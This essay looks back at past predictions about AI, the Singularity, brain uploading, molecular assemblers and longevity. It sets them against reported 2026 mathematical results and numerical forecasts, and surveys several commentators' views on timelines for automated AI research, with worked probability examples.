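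Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was hard. He wrote that flight looked fifty years off or impossible when it was a hundred years away, and still looked fifty years off when it was five years away. For example, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. This was a good reply, but it applies equally to Yudkowsky himself, who ten years earlier had been sure that he could build AI in five years.

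Eighteen years later, AI had begun to settle famous mathematical problems. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the first version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. He also quotes Aaronson's summary of his thoughts on AI's run of mathematical results, "HOLY SHIT" repeated four times. Aaronson's guess of millennia was about human-level AI in general, so the proofs don't strictly refute it, but hardly anyone who takes them seriously would now make that guess.

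John Horgan argued in *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 report on the Singularity that neuroscientists were nowhere near understanding how brains produce minds. He was right, but engineers turned out not to need that understanding. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan recalls interviewing Yudkowsky in 2008 and groups him with the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, as a smart person with preposterous beliefs.

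Carrico's 2013 sentence about AI's champions was true when he wrote it. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, had thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five predictions, including that one and others by Kurzweil and by the critics Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. A long run of failed predictions is a weak reason for doubt, because someone who said every year from 1956 that AI was not about to arrive would have been right for more than half a century without knowing anything about computers, and would have kept saying it however close AI came.

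Carrico also wrote that we should no more expect superintelligence from Moore's Law than from a growing pile of sand or abacuses. He was right that chips don't turn into minds by themselves, but faster chips turned out to be a large part of what neural networks needed. Researchers had sketched these networks in the 1950s and 60s, long before computers could run large ones. In 2012, a year before his essay appeared, a neural network trained on graphics chips won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

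Carrico wrote in 2009 that the organisations lacked serious grants and that serious journals did not cite their leaders, which was roughly accurate. But in 2010 the founders of DeepMind, then a start-up, met one of their first big investors, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Carrico was right about whether these people were scientists, but that didn't help anyone foresee their influence.

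### Eighteen months of forecasts

Most of these claims are one person's guess about one distant event. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and careers, checked a more useful set of predictions, numerical forecasts from the previous year and a half that included his own.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
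| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
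| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | 100 billion by July |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on the economy and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None |

Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, were among those who expected the slowest progress. Todd also expected progress to be too slow, although he was more bullish than most. The researchers' worst forecasts were about mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than a thousand of them was that AI would take about thirty years to solve something like one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each. OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about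 the flow of fluids, 21 months later. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had expected anything of the kind, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Mostly, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. Todd found that when they said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to eighteen. Their announcements were more informative than one would expect from people trying to raise money, probably because they had seen models that nobody else had.

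Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Second, he underestimated gains that started from low scores. When progress is steady, a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test is as big a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, but he had been treating it like a rise from 10 to 12.

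Eighteen months of fast progress is a narrow sample, and forecasters who underestimated it could easily overcorrect. Todd may already have overcorrected on revenue, with a median forecast of 225 billion dollars for all the leading companies at the end of 2026. Many of the measures are also tests with right answers, the kind of task at which AI has improved most.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania separates two predictions that people in the industry tend to make together: that AI will improve very fast, and that it will transform the world. He thinks they have clearly been right about the first, and that this makes the lack of growth, job losses and changes to daily life more puzzling. Vinge listed "true technological unemployment" among the symptoms of an approaching Singularity, but it has not appeared yet.

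### Patel, Erdil and the next few years

The results in mathematics have led some people to shorten their forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. After that, he expects automated research to produce so much progress in a single year that AI will equal the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

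Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he has argued for a year and a half that the models' poor ability to learn makes them less productive. He still thinks it "totally wrong" that a system like OpenAI's GPT-6 could automate all office work. His forecast depends on AI getting good at AI research first and gaining the other skills as a result.

Others had revised their predictions in the same direction that month, after METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction but suspects that some people are overreacting and others are only catching up with evidence they should have noticed months earlier. He gives a somewhat less than 50% chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027.

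Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, doubts that better research tools will lead to superintelligence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run thousands of chips together. He argues that this will make experiments much easier, leaving good ideas scarcer than good engineering, but will not make the resulting models dramatically different in kind.

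Ege Erdil also expects a longer wait. His median date for full automation is 2040. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance above 50 percent and expects superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many people considered wild. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario.

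Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities do not differ hugely. Suppose you trust them equally today, and take Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50 percent. If 2029 arrives without an explosion, the odds would shift to 62 to 38 in Erdil's favour, because he gave that outcome an 80 percent chance and Kokotajlo gave it 50. If the explosion comes, they would shift to 71 to 29 in Kokotajlo's favour. Neither result would discredit either man. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, expects people to say otherwise if 2027 passes quietly, and compares this to the credibility Nate Silver would have lost in 2016 if Hillary Clinton had won after he had given Donald Trump a real chance.

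Erdil is an enthusiast by the standards of 2008, when sceptics talked about centuries. He gives a one-in-five chance to something that could happen in about two years. He also made checkable predictions for 2027: AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and AI that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### Uploads, assemblers and long lives

The other superlative technologies have no record like this. Uploading has hardly begun, and researchers have mapped the complete wiring of an adult brain only in a tiny worm and the fruit fly. To meet Yudkowsky's estimate of 2040, they would have fourteen years to go from mapping a fly's brain to mapping a human's, and to learn how to turn a map into a working mind.

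Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built a molecular assembler either. In 2017, chemists at the University of Manchester built a molecular robot whose arm could put together any of four different molecules, depending on which chemicals they added. It drifted in a solution, which is closer to the soft machinery of cells that Richard Jones describes than to Drexler's rigid factories. In a 1981 paper, Drexler proposed designing new proteins as the first step towards assemblers. Biochemists can now do that routinely, with a lot of help from AI, and David Baker's work on it earned him a share of the same Nobel Prize as the DeepMind scientists. The rest of the route from proteins to assemblers is as unclear as it was.

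Kurzweil's nearest deadline is for longevity. The New Republic reports his prediction that people will begin to reach "longevity escape velocity" this decade, meaning that medicine would add more than a year to a person's remaining life for every year that passes. Life expectancy in the United States rose by about one year between 2005 and 2023, so the rate would have to go up roughly twentyfold. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122, still has the longest life on record, and nobody alive is within four years of it. The drug rapamycin makes mice live some 10 to 25 percent longer, but nobody has shown that it does the same for people.

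### How far the success carries over

The enthusiasts were laughed at over AI and turned out to be right, but that does not make them probably right about the rest. An invented example shows why. Suppose that in 1999 you thought there was a 10 percent chance that Kurzweil understood technology in general, a 30 percent chance that he understood only computing, and a 60 percent chance that he was guessing. Suppose also that his forecast about AI had an 80 percent chance of coming true if he understood computing, whether or not he understood other technology, and a 20 percent chance if he was guessing. The forecast comes true, but then most of his forecasts about bodies and materials fail. Such a run of failures has a 20 percent chance if he understood technology in general and an 80 percent chance otherwise. The probability that he understood technology in general therefore rises to about 18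 percent after the AI forecast comes true, then falls to about 5 percent after the failures.

| | At first | After AI succeeds | After the other forecasts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| He understands technology in general | 10% | 18% | 5% |
| He understands only computing | 30% | 55% | 63% |
| He is guessing | 60% | 27% | 32% |

The success makes both flattering explanations more likely, but it doesn't favour either, because it was equally likely under both. After the failures, there is less reason to think he has general insight than there was at the start.

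A better argument for expecting one success to lead to others is that AI might become an excellent researcher and work out how to slow ageing or read a brain, whether or not Kurzweil had any insight into biology. AI has helped in this way with protein design. How much it would help with the rest depends on how long the experiments take, because a trial that has to run for twenty years would still take that long.

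How quickly an AI helps solve an old problem does not show how much faster than humans it thinks. The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years. If an AI had needed a month for its part of the proof, it would be wrong to conclude that it had thought two thousand times faster than the human race, because mathematicians did not spend those 167 years producing the same proof more slowly. They failed to find it, but they built up much of the mathematics that anyone working on the problem now relies on. Nobody knows how long they would have needed without AI, so the speedup cannot be calculated.

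The largest numbers depend on copying human brains, but engineers built AI by training models on data, so there is no slow human original to measure a speed-up factor against. Person-years also require someone to live them. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is just as valid if the machine that found it felt nothing, so it is no evidence that 10^58 digital minds would have lives to count.
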